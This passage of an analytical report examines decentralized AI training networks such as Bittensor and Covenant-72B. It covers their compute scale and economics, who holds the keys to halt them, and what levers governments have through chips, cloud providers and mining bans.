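Clark thought people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but called it "a bit old fashioned in 2026". The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, gives a clearer measure of the gap to the leading models. Epoch AI put INTELLECT-1 at about 98, level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model trained with a similar amount of computing. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

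Covenant-72B also has to compete with models that companies give away. The best of these, mostly Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed models. Someone choosing a free model for its abilities would have no reason to pick Covenant-72B.

### Teutonic-I: a higher score from a smaller model

After Covenant AI left Bittensor, others took over the subnet where it had trained its model. In August 2026 they published Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, although they market it as a 10-billion-parameter model. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model scored 75.3% on MMLU and beat Covenant-72B on ten of eleven tests.

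Teutonic-I came out of a contest in which miners downloaded the current best model, improved it however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. An evaluation program ran both models on the same passages of text and compared their losses. The challenger became the new "king" only if its loss was lower by at least 0.0015 and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 comparisons run over 70 days.

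This is good evidence that a token can motivate strangers to improve a model, but it doesn't show that their computers can work together on a large one, because miners trained their challengers separately. As in the old Subnet 9, every miner needed enough hardware for the whole model. Dendrite Holdings doesn't report how much computing the miners used. It also doesn't describe the model the contest started from, so it is unclear how much of Teutonic-I's ability the miners added.

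The scores may be misleading for two more reasons. Miners chose their own training data, and Dendrite Holdings doesn't report checking whether the data included test questions. The test conditions may also have differed between models. The Covenant-72B scores in the comparison match those Lidin and colleagues obtained without giving the model any worked examples. If Teutonic-I was given worked examples, which usually raise scores, it had an advantage.

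TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reported that Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, was discussing plans for a trillion-parameter run while the contest was improving a one-billion-parameter model.

### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect's later models are more capable than INTELLECT-1, but they reveal little about what a network can train.

INTELLECT-2 inherited most of its ability from its starting model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. Prime Intellect reported only small gains over QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming, and these could partly be chance. The run therefore showed that contributors could share the work of reinforcement learning, but not that their work made the model much better.

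Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally on an ordinary cluster, so the model's results don't show what contributors can do over the internet.

### What the networks serve

A network can offer users a much better model than any it has trained. Some Bittensor subnets specialize in inference, including Chutes, the largest subnet by market value in May 2026. Chutes mostly runs models made elsewhere. According to *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026), in August it was promoting DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had just added Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Customers paid $0.44 per million word fragments they sent to DeepSeek's model and $1.32 per million it produced.

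Such a network is therefore as capable in practice as the best open-weight models. For now, it depends on companies to make those models, so it improves whenever a company releases a better one, even if the network itself has trained nothing. If companies stopped releasing them, the network would stop improving unless it could train good models of its own.

#### How much people use them

Chutes served more text in early 2026 than it does now, but much of that was unprofitable. Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, explains that the company cut its volume by 45% in six weeks, mainly by ending these arrangements:

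- A sponsored free service used about 20 billion word fragments a day.
- A free daily allowance for about 11,000 users took another 10 billion and earned nothing.
- A privately hosted model also took about 10 billion, and cost nine times as much to run as it brought in.
- Several companies were running their business through $20-a-month subscriptions, with up to $6,400 of usage on a single account.

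Estimates of Chutes' total traffic vary widely. According to the site Own Your Mind, Chutes claimed 160 billion word fragments a day in spring 2026. Its traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many AI providers, had peaked at about 42 billion a day in February and then fallen to about 7 billion. Chutes also sells directly to customers, so both figures could be right.

Chutes's revenue suggests that it was serving fewer word fragments by summer. DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects, recorded $380,525 in revenue for July. Chutes (2026) reported that it was earning a record $340,000 per trillion word fragments that month, and an average of $282,000 over the previous 90 days. At those rates, it was serving between 36 and 44 billion word fragments a day in July.

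Chutes served a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts usage of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter alone at 3 trillion word fragments a day, roughly 70 to 80 times as much as Chutes served in total.

Use of blockchain-based AI services is growing, but more slowly than the wider market. Seven of them together processed 226 billion tokens (word fragments) a day in October, 7.5 times as much as in January, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). By comparison, OpenRouter's volume grew 20-fold between the start of the year and early September, to about 20 trillion tokens a day. The seven services' January total works out at about 30 billion a day, less than Chutes alone was handling then, so the count may leave Chutes out.

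### How much computing the training runs used

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of a training run, because it leaves out how much text the model learned from. A better measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*. For each word fragment, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and twice as many to work out the corrections, which makes six in all. For Covenant-72B, the total is:

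6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion word fragments ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The same formula gives these totals for other runs:

| Run | Parameters | Word fragments | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (data center) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
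| Agora | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used the least computing by far. Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, trained it to test whether its system could handle a model of that size. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the company used 48 rented GPUs in five US data centers and stopped after about two days because of the cost. The system ran about 65% as fast as it would have with all the GPUs in one place, which is impressive for a model split into 16 parts. But at 9,000 word fragments per second, it would have needed almost four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did. Macrocosmos plans to open later runs to strangers.

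The contest that produced Teutonic-I has a successor, and the size of its model is also misleading. According to the model card that greyAll posted as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the model has about 110 billion parameters but uses only about 7.3 billion of them for each word fragment. In August its parameters were still random numbers. Miners would have to train it on about 11 trillion word fragments to use as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

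#### The distance to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Its examples ranged from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which participants were still training at the time, falls near the top of that range.

Data centers have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second when training a model. At that speed, it could do all the computation used to train Covenant-72B in under half an hour.

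Epoch AI thought the network training Covenant-72B was about 300 times slower than a site like the one in Atlanta, but the real difference was probably larger. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant trained on 192 passages of 2,048 word fragments each at every step. With 30 steps in a round and an average of 16.9 contributors, the network processed about 200 million word fragments per round. At that rate, training would have taken about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 81 days without interruption. That implies a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the Atlanta site.

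### Whether the networks could catch up

Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will be what stops these networks. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods to reduce traffic. Epoch AI calculates that sending fewer and more heavily rounded numbers would have allowed a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers normally increase training text in proportion to model size, so a model eight times larger takes about 64 times as much computing. Sending updates while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple the computing. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. But nobody has yet combined all these methods in a large run, and some make the model slightly worse.

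The harder problem is gathering enough processors. Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs had been growing by about 20 times a year, while the largest runs in data centers had grown by 5 times a year. If both trends continued from a gap of 1,000 times, the networks would catch up after *t* years, where:

1,000 × 5ᵗ = 20ᵗ, so 4ᵗ = 1,000 and *t* ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, presumably because it used more exact figures. A 2,000-fold gap instead of a 1,000-fold one, for instance, would add half a year. Either way, the networks would not catch up before about the end of 2030.

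The estimated time to catch up is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI derives its rate from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If that increase took five years, growth was about 14-fold a year, and catching up would take more than six and a half years. If a network of 10,000 machines also needed six times as much computing, as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests, that would add more than a year.

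#### Growth in 2026

Growth over the past year has fallen short of the trend. A 20-fold increase from the range Epoch AI gave in December 2025 would put the largest training run over the internet between 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, which still appears to be the largest run by independent participants, used less than half of the lower figure.

A single large run could restore the trend after one slow year, so the networks' rapid growth may not be over. But training runs in data centers kept growing, and if the largest grew another fivefold in 2026, the gap is now about 5,000-fold.

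#### How large a network could get

Epoch AI compares the networks with two projects to which huge numbers of people contributed hardware. One of them, Folding@home, performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A network that kept up that speed for 100 days could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

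Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Its mining machines can't train AI models, but Epoch AI estimates that the machines and the buildings that house them cost about $30 billion. The same money could buy an AI data center that uses a gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Upper limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B | Time to reach it at 20 times a year |
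|---|---|---|---|
| As much computing as Folding@home | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 40 times | 1.2 years |
| As much money as Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10²⁷ | About 6,300 times | 2.9 years |

In both cases, the networks would hit the limit long before they could catch up. Catching up would take five years of growing 20-fold a year, which is more than three-million-fold in total.

Epoch AI is more hopeful about how long the growth could continue. It concludes that future runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as today's, and that the current growth rate of 20 times a year could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at that rate a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. If the increase were spread over three to six years, the networks would grow by only about 4 times a year, which is slower than the leading companies,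 and would fall further behind.

The leading companies may also slow down, since training runs that grow fivefold every year soon become extremely expensive. But even if their largest runs only doubled each year, a network growing 20-fold a year would need three years to close a 1,000-fold gap. By then the network would have grown 8,000-fold, which is still beyond the limit suggested by Bitcoin.

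In theory, processors are plentiful. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s around the world, and the largest data center had less than 2% of them. Many sit idle part of the time. But Agar described a worldwide shortage of GPUs in March 2026 that was making them more expensive. When chips are scarce, owners can easily rent out spare ones for cash, so a network has to pay more to attract them.

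### Who would pay for larger runs

Bittensor pays its participants mostly in newly created TAO. In early May 2026, when one TAO was worth about $280, the 3,600 created each day were worth about $370 million a year. At the $212 price listed in DefiLlama's *TAO*, they would be worth about $280 million a year.

Income from outside is much smaller. Gaspar, who has a financial interest in Bittensor's success, reports revenue of about $17 million a year. This revenue consists of transaction fees and fees for registering new subnets, not payments for AI services. Registering a subnet mainly gives people a chance to earn emissions. DefiLlama lists the registration price at about 700 TAO, or $148,000, so about 115 registrations a year would account for all $17 million.

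The accounts of individual subnets show what customers pay for AI. Chutes took in about $3.5 million in the first eight months of 2026, and its monthly revenue was lower in the summer than in the spring. Gaspar found several subnets with revenue of more than $1 million a year. DefiLlama quotes an estimate of $43 million in AI revenue for the first quarter, which is hard to believe because Chutes, one of the biggest earners, made only $1.4 million that quarter.

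#### What the emissions could buy

Covenant-72B was cheap by industry standards. Cruz puts the price of renting one participant's eight GPUs at about $50 an hour. On average, 24.4 participants were active, so 81 days of training would have cost about $2.4 million.

At that price, a year of Bittensor's emissions would pay for a single training run of about 5.6 × 10²⁵ to 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than 100 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but only about one-ninth to one-seventh of the compute needed for a run on the scale of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

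Even this is too generous, because it assumes that every other subnet gives up its share and that miners can sell all their tokens without pushing down the price. Gaspar found that in May only four subnet tokens could absorb $1 million of trading without their price moving more than 2%.

A higher TAO price would buy more computing. But if hardware costs and the share of emissions spent on training stayed the same, the price would have to rise 20-fold a year for computing to grow 20-fold a year. Bittensor's tokens were worth $2.4 billion in total in May, and after two years of such growth they would have to be worth nearly $1 trillion.

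Token prices can also fall. Chutes' token lost 35% in the 30 days to November 26, 2026, leaving it about 90% below its June 2025 peak. A miner earning the same number of tokens could pay for a third less computing than a month earlier. The next TAO halving, which DefiLlama expects in a little under four years, will halve the network's budget unless TAO's price doubles or customers make up the difference.

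#### Whether the subsidy is a weakness

Critics quoted by Gaspar argue that Bittensor pays subnets far more than their work is worth, and that many of their products couldn't survive without the subsidy. DefiLlama estimates that inference subnets receive 22 to 40 times as much in emissions as they earn from customers, which gives the critics some support, though DefiLlama warns that the underlying data is unverified.

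Gaspar replies that venture capitalists also subsidize AI companies for years before those companies make a profit. He adds that Bitcoin faces the same decline in emissions, and that one very successful subnet could justify the value of the whole network.

The comparison with venture capital is partly fair, because early losses don't show that a business will fail. But the leading AI companies can show investors fast-growing sales when they ask for more money, while Chutes' revenue has been flat or falling. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker, because people can value bitcoin for its scarcity alone, and its miners don't have to produce anything that customers want. A network that trains AI models has to keep buying more computing power just to avoid falling further behind.

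### What would settle the question

A completed training run would be more convincing than any forecast. If independent participants trained a new model with about 10²⁵ FLOP by spring 2027, a year after Covenant-72B appeared, growth of 20 times a year would still be plausible. The organizers would have to publish how much computing each participant contributed, to show that the network wasn't just one company's rented cluster. They would also have to test the model on questions written after its training ended and compare it with a model trained using the same amount of computing in a data center.

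If the largest run is still about the size of Covenant-72B at the end of 2027, the rapid growth will clearly have stopped. Even a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not put the networks at the frontier, since it would be about 50 times smaller than one on the scale of Grok 4. For larger runs, the networks would probably need customers whose payments cover the miners' costs, because new tokens alone are unlikely to pay for them.

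## Who can stop a network from the inside

A few people can stop the Bittensor blockchain, and they did so in 2024, although co-founder Jacob Steeves promises that the AI services it pays for are "unclosable". Bittensor's documentation describes these people's powers, and its developers say they intend to give those powers up.

### The keys to Bittensor

A program called the *runtime* contains the blockchain's rules, from payments to registration. *Sudo* is privileged access that lets its holder replace the runtime or change its settings directly. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a group called the Triumvirate controls this access with three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the nonprofit that has led most of the network's development. Bittensor (2026) adds that any two keys are enough to use sudo, and that the foundation chose the keyholders from developers it trusts.

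Two people can change almost any rule on Bittensor, including, in principle, the limit of 21 million TAO. Bitcoin's limit is harder to change because each person who runs its software decides whether to install a new version. Bittensor instead distributes a new runtime through the blockchain itself. At the July 2026 upgrade, Arbos told people who run the network's computers that they didn't need to install anything to keep following the chain.

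Bittensor's *Release process* describes the steps of an upgrade:

1. An automated system builds the new runtime and tries it out on two test networks.
2. The system proposes the upgrade on the main network and signs with its own key, which supplies one of two required approvals.
3. Two Triumvirate members sign, which supplies the other.
4. The blockchain switches to the new runtime.

One such upgrade was waiting for signatures in late August. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, a notice from the GitHub account that hosts Bittensor's code, gave the Triumvirate members the command for signing it. It also explained how anyone else could build the program from the public code and check that it matched the upgrade, so outsiders can see what is about to change but can't stop it.

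These steps protect Bittensor against a hacker who takes over the developers' GitHub account, but less so against the keyholders. The automated system only has permission to use sudo on the Triumvirate's behalf, so two members could probably upgrade the network without the system.

Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) describes a Senate of the 12 validators with the most stake, which voted on the Triumvirate's proposals. In its 2025 documentation, Bittensor presented the Senate as a defense against stolen keys, because an attacker would also have needed a majority of its seats. By mid-2026 the developers had removed this voting system from the runtime without replacing it.

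Bittensor's Triumvirate still seems to be in charge. As of November 11, 2026, none of the upgrades on the network's release list since July, including upcoming ones, launches a new system of governance.

### Who produces the blocks

The foundation also has control through block production. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved computers can add blocks, an arrangement called *proof of authority*. Whoever has sudo can change the list of approved computers. These computers take turns adding blocks, and a block becomes final when computers with more than two-thirds of the voting weight agree. Anyone can run a computer that checks the blockchain and passes on transactions, but that doesn't put it on the approved list.

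In January, Bittensor's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026) stated that the Opentensor Foundation did this work itself. That matters for censorship as well as shutdown, because if all the approved computers ignore a user, that user has no other way to use the network.

The developers plan to switch to *nominated proof of stake*, in which token holders choose block producers by putting stake behind candidates. In August 2026 they expected to do this within about a year. Their February roadmap listed two obstacles. They had not decided how to pay the new block producers, and a feature that hides pending transactions from profiteers relied on a key held by the block producer, which is acceptable only while users trust that producer.

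### The halt of July 2024

The foundation stopped the blockchain on July 2, 2024, while a thief was emptying users' wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline:

- **7:06 p.m. UTC:** The thief began moving TAO out of the wallets.
- **7:26 p.m.:** The foundation noticed an unusual volume of transfers.
- **7:41 p.m.:** The foundation put the block producers behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect to them, and transactions stopped.

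The foundation took 15 minutes to stop the network after noticing the theft. The clock times it gave may be wrong. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024), published at 10:47 p.m. US Eastern time, put the last block about three hours earlier. That would fit if the foundation's times were Eastern instead of UTC, an error that would not change the intervals.

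The thief had obtained the wallets' keys through a malicious copy of Bittensor's software on PyPI, a public library of Python code. People downloaded it between May 22 and May 29, and when they later unlocked their keys for certain operations, the software sent the keys to the thief. The thief took about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. Someone using Steeves's online name, const, announced in the community's chat that the team had "fully halted transactions on-chain". The network was still down on the morning of July 4.

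Most wallet owners would have wanted the blockchain halted that evening, but the halt also showed that the foundation could stop Bittensor's ledger without anyone else's consent. It apparently didn't even need sudo, because disconnecting the block producers was enough. Two years later, Bittensor's documentation still described the same kind of block production.

The halt was not meant to stop an AI model and would have been a poor way to do it. It froze transfers and payments, but miners could keep their own computers running. A miner with a model already loaded could have kept answering anyone able to reach it. A training run like Covenant-72B's might also have continued for a while, because its participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage rather than the blockchain. The halt could not affect models that people had already downloaded.

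A permanent halt would do more damage, because most miners depend on new TAO and would presumably leave without it. The foundation can stop the existing blockchain within minutes, but it can't prevent participants who want to continue from copying the ledger and the code, appointing their own block producers and starting a rival blockchain, called a *fork*. The fork's tokens would have value only if miners, investors and exchanges accepted them.

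### The planned replacement for sudo

Bittensor's developers have designed a system that would take sudo away from the Triumvirate. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, sets out how a change to the network would pass:

1. One of up to 20 approved *proposers* submits the change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. If two members approve, the change moves on. If two object, or time runs out, it fails.
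3. Up to 32 large stakeholders review it. Sixteen seats go to people with the most stake among those who run validators on the main network, and 16 go to the owners of the highest-priced subnets.
4. The change takes effect after a delay unless at least 51% of the reviewers object. The delay starts at 24 hours and can grow to two days as objections come in. If 75% approve, the change takes effect in the next block.

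With all 32 seats filled, it would take 17 objections to cancel a change and 24 approvals to speed it up. If 16 reviewers objected and the other 16 did nothing, the change would go ahead.

Until people fill the review seats, nobody could object, so any change that two Triumvirate members approved would take effect when the delay ended. The seats could stay empty for some time. Stakeholders need about 30 days of recorded holdings to qualify, and subnet owners are considered only if their subnets are at least 180 days old. If either group has fewer than 16 eligible candidates, its existing membership stays in place, so at the start it would remain empty.

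Even a full panel might not be very independent. The seats change hands every 60 days, but they go to the largest stakeholders, and a small number of wallets hold most of the stake. Each wallet can have only one of the subnet owners' seats, but one person can own several wallets.

The plan has also become weaker in two ways. In the February version, each group of 16 could cancel a change by itself, so nine objections might have been enough, although the developers had not settled how to count the votes. Each group could also have replaced one Triumvirate member every six months. The August version has no such elections. Replacing a member requires the Triumvirate's approval, like any other change, so two members can protect each other's seats indefinitely.

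#### Whether the plan would make a safety halt harder

Suppose a subnet is paying miners to run a dangerous model. Today, two keyholders could change the rules to cut off its payments. Under the plan, they would need a proposer to submit the change, which would normally wait about a day unless 24 reviewers agreed to speed it up. Seventeen reviewers who were profiting from the model could cancel the change.

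The Triumvirate would lose its power to act alone but keep its veto. If it refused to order a halt, the reviewers could not order one themselves, because they can only vote on changes that it has already approved.

A day's delay might not matter much for the dangerous model, since cutting off payments wouldn't stop it immediately. But a day would be far too long in a theft like the one in 2024, so the developers have a practical reason to keep some way of halting the network quickly.

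For now, the foundation could still halt the network by disconnecting the block producers, since the plan does nothing to prevent this. The move to nominated proof of stake could make a halt much harder. If independent operators produced the blocks, those with at least a third of the voting weight would have to stop to prevent new blocks from becoming final. Arranging that within 15 minutes would be difficult unless a few operators held most of that weight.

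### Stopping a single subnet

Participants can also shut off the money to one subnet while the rest of Bittensor keeps running. Validators have traditionally dealt with abusive subnets by giving scores that burn the miners' rewards. Gaspar explains that when all 128 places are full and someone registers a new subnet, the blockchain removes the subnet with the lowest average token price and converts its tokens back into TAO. New subnets are exempt for four months.

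*Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?*, TAO Daily's summary of a podcast with five longtime participants, reports that this happened to Subnet 67 within a week of its token's collapse. The participants also discussed giving the Triumvirate and Senate the power to dissolve subnets, but only for a "five-alarm fire". TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports on Steeves's more recent plans, from May 2026. Once the new system was running, proposers could vote to cut off new tokens to subnets that were clearly abusing the network.

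These methods are meant to deal with fraud and failure, not dangerous AI. The price rule would not remove a subnet that was harmful but popular with investors. A subnet that earned enough from customers could also keep running without Bittensor's support.

### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI made the most serious accusation of misused control when it announced its departure from Bittensor on April 9, 2026. The company ran three subnets, and its founder, Sam Dare, had previously worked at the Opentensor Foundation. The Block quoted Dare's claim that Steeves had taken "punitive actions" and had "never relinquished control" of the network.

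Steeves replied the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What both accounts support |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do that, but he sold some of his tokens in the subnets | He sold tokens |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and Dare remained a moderator | He restricted Dare for a time |
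| He retired the subnets' infrastructure without agreement | He doesn't know what this means | Nothing |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold tokens during the dispute |
| He controls the Triumvirate | He did not answer this | Three people hold the keys |

The first disagreement may be partly about words. Under the rule in force that April, a subnet received less new TAO when people sold its tokens. Steeves could therefore have reduced Covenant AI's funding without special powers, by selling tokens as any large investor could. The size of any reduction depends on how much he sold and when, which the blockchain records, but those records can't show why he sold.

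The last allegation matters most for shutdown. According to Yellow, a website called Tao Papers appeared on the day of Dare's letter with an analysis of 41 network upgrades since 2023. The analysis claimed that 38 of them had been proposed, signed first and deployed from computers Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders had signed within minutes. If this is accurate, Steeves was running the upgrade process. That wouldn't prove the others would have signed anything he gave them, because they could have discussed the upgrades privately beforehand. A better test would be an upgrade that Steeves wanted and the other two refused.

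Gaspar is more sympathetic to Steeves. He writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, and he repeats Steeves's claim that Dare wanted to use Covenant-72B to raise money. He also reports that AI wrote Dare's letter, though that doesn't affect whether its claims are true. Covenant AI put pressure on prices itself. It sold all its subnet tokens, which fell by as much as 40% almost immediately, and Yellow reports that it also sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

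At least one of the subnets survived after their owner left. In index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token*, Steeves said miners were already organizing to keep the subnets running, and a new team later used one to produce Teutonic-I. A subnet can therefore outlast the company that built it, at least while the network keeps paying.

On the night of the exit, Steeves also announced a rule that lets people take over older subnets by locking up tokens. When it took effect in July, a takeover was possible once participants had together locked up more than 10% of a subnet's tokens. An August upgrade instead required a single participant to reach 18%. The change may have been sensible, since it made hostile takeovers more expensive, but by then token holders had no formal vote on such rules.

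### How the other networks compare

The other networks are mostly easier to stop from the inside, because a company organizes the work.

| Network | Who can change the rules | Who admits participants | Who coordinates the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Any two of three keyholders | Nobody; miners pay to register | Each subnet's owner and validators |
| Psyche | Whoever holds the contract's upgrade key, if one remains | Nous Research, on the test network | A smart contract on Solana |
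| Prime Intellect | The company | The company for INTELLECT-1; open entry for INTELLECT-2 | The company |
| Agora | Pluralis | Pluralis, through its gatekeeper program | Pluralis's own machines |
| Gensyn | Probably a small group, as on most similar blockchains | Open to traders; invitation needed to create markets at launch | No official shared training remains |

Pluralis had the simplest way to shut down a network, because the Agora run couldn't continue without the company's own machines. It could also have used its gatekeeper to turn away newcomers and let the run shrink as people left.

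Psyche goes further by running its coordinator as a smart contract on Solana's computers, so Nous Research can't stop it by switching off a server. But developers on Solana can normally keep a key that lets them replace a contract's code. Unless Nous has given up that key, it can change or disable the coordinator. Even without the key, a company that decides who may supply computing power can stop a run by approving nobody.

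Prime Intellect organized its own training runs and moved INTELLECT-3 to an ordinary cluster when that suited its plans. Gensyn has ended its official shared training. No government had to order either change. A company's change in strategy can close a service as effectively as a government order, and people who hoped for guaranteed access have no more say in it than customers of an ordinary AI company.

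Bittensor spreads the daily work more widely than these companies do. Anyone can register as a miner, and the foundation doesn't run the subnets. Its control is concentrated in the blockchain underneath them.

### Whether central control is temporary

In their February roadmap, Bittensor's developers call it an "operationally centralized project" and explain that the foundation kept control to protect the network while it was young. This defense is reasonable because new software has bugs, and the 2024 theft showed why users might want someone able to act quickly. The developers plan to hand over block production, sudo and decision-making together.

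The delays make the promise to give up control less convincing. The developer l0r1s submitted code for the new governance system in November 2025 (*Governance*, 2025) and merged it into a development version of the software on June 9, 2026. Ten days later, a draft of Bittensor's documentation, *Governance* (2026), described the system as live from June 24. The system did not go live then or at any point that summer, when Steeves had promised it. The August documentation still listed it as unreleased, and the November list of upcoming releases didn't include it. An announcement is not enough to show that the developers have given up control, though a late launch doesn't mean that they are insincere.

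Steeves stepped down as the OpenTensor Foundation's chief executive in February 2026, but that doesn't settle who can stop the network. In TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*, he said that "not much will change" except his legal authority, and that he would keep writing code for the blockchain. The foundation also plans to dissolve. That would remove an organization that a government could pressure, but whoever held the sudo keys could still use them.

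Control can also change hands and remain just as concentrated. In April 2026 the foundation transferred nine code repositories, including Bittensor's main tools for users, to an organization called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that this gave one new organization control of the network's only client software. By July the developers had combined the tools and the blockchain's code in a single repository under another name, RaoFoundation. Users still depended on one source for their software, the kind of dependence the thief exploited in 2024.

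Changes that anyone can check would be better evidence. The public code would show that no small group can replace the runtime on its own. Many unrelated operators would produce the blocks, and the blockchain would keep running when the foundation disconnected its machines. The reviewers would have canceled at least one change that the Triumvirate wanted, or the network would have replaced a Triumvirate member who wanted to stay.

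The new system would also have to survive a serious dispute. Bittensor's developers removed an earlier voting body. If Steeves and the other keyholders followed a decision they opposed and could not reverse, that would be stronger evidence that central control had ended.

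## What governments and companies can do from the outside

If the people who hold Bittensor's keys refuse to stop something dangerous, or have given up the keys as they promise to, a government would have to act on things the network needs but doesn't control. These include processors, data centers, online storage, the exchanges where people sell tokens, and the people who organize the work. Acting on some of these could stop a particular training run within an hour, while acting on others would take years to have any effect.

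### Chips and export controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that governments can control AI chips more easily because they are physical goods with an extremely concentrated supply chain. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022, and the controls also cover the machines that make them.

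Export controls need the cooperation of a few manufacturers, their distributors and customs officials. They work slowly because they restrict new sales, and chips already sold keep running for years.

Export controls can't prevent small training runs. Covenant-72B typically ran on about 200 B200 chips, and someone will always have that many to spare. At the same speed per chip and over the same period, a run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 200,000 B200s, and few groups could buy that many without attracting attention. Export controls are therefore better at limiting how large a network can grow than at stopping one that already exists.

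Kryś and colleagues expect these controls to remain useful, because the new training methods change how people connect chips but don't reduce the number they need. They suggest that governments also consider controlling chips' memory and the equipment that links chips inside a server. Very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

### Data centers and cloud companies

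A cloud company can suspend a customer's account almost immediately. Ansari rates this as one of the few enforcement methods that governments could use today, since cloud companies already do it routinely.

This method would probably reach many participants in a run like Covenant-72B. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, more than most homes could supply continuously, so most participants presumably kept theirs in data centers. The method would not reach machines that people keep on their own premises, and it depends on cooperation from every country where participants rent servers.

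Finding the right customers could be difficult. Cloud companies keep usage records, and Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody was trying to hide in those tests, and an order for one eight-chip server is unremarkable. All the Covenant-72B servers together would have drawn only about 0.35 megawatts, compared with well over 100 for the largest runs, so investigators looking for unusual electricity use would have missed them. That search would have been unnecessary in this case, because Covenant AI ran the project in public and the blockchain recorded who held a place.

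Existing reporting rules would not have covered the run either. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times as much as Covenant-72B used. A 2023 US order required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, but the Covenant-72B network reached only about 7 × 10¹⁶. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ansari says these rules also rely on companies to report their own figures. A network without an operator might have nobody to file the report. The laws in his April 2026 survey regulate developers, chip sales and cloud companies, and none covers a training run that no one is in charge of.

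### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 crackdown on Bitcoin mining was the largest test of shutting down a network's hardware. Provinces began closing mines in May and June, and the central government banned mining nationwide in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university group that tracks mining, estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 44% in May to zero in July.

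Bitcoin kept running, although its total computing power fell by about half before recovering by the end of the year as miners moved or competitors expanded. The US share more than doubled between April and August, to 35%. By September the Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share was back up to 22%, which suggests that some miners had continued in secret.

The episode shows that a ban in one country can push the work into others. But AI training would have more trouble recovering, for several reasons:

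- Bitcoin automatically makes its puzzles easier when miners leave, so blocks soon return to their normal pace. A training run has no such adjustment. With half the processors, it needs about twice as long.
- Bitcoin machines can do almost nothing else, so their owners had to move them or lose their investment. The owner of an AI server can obey a ban and rent the server to another customer the same day.
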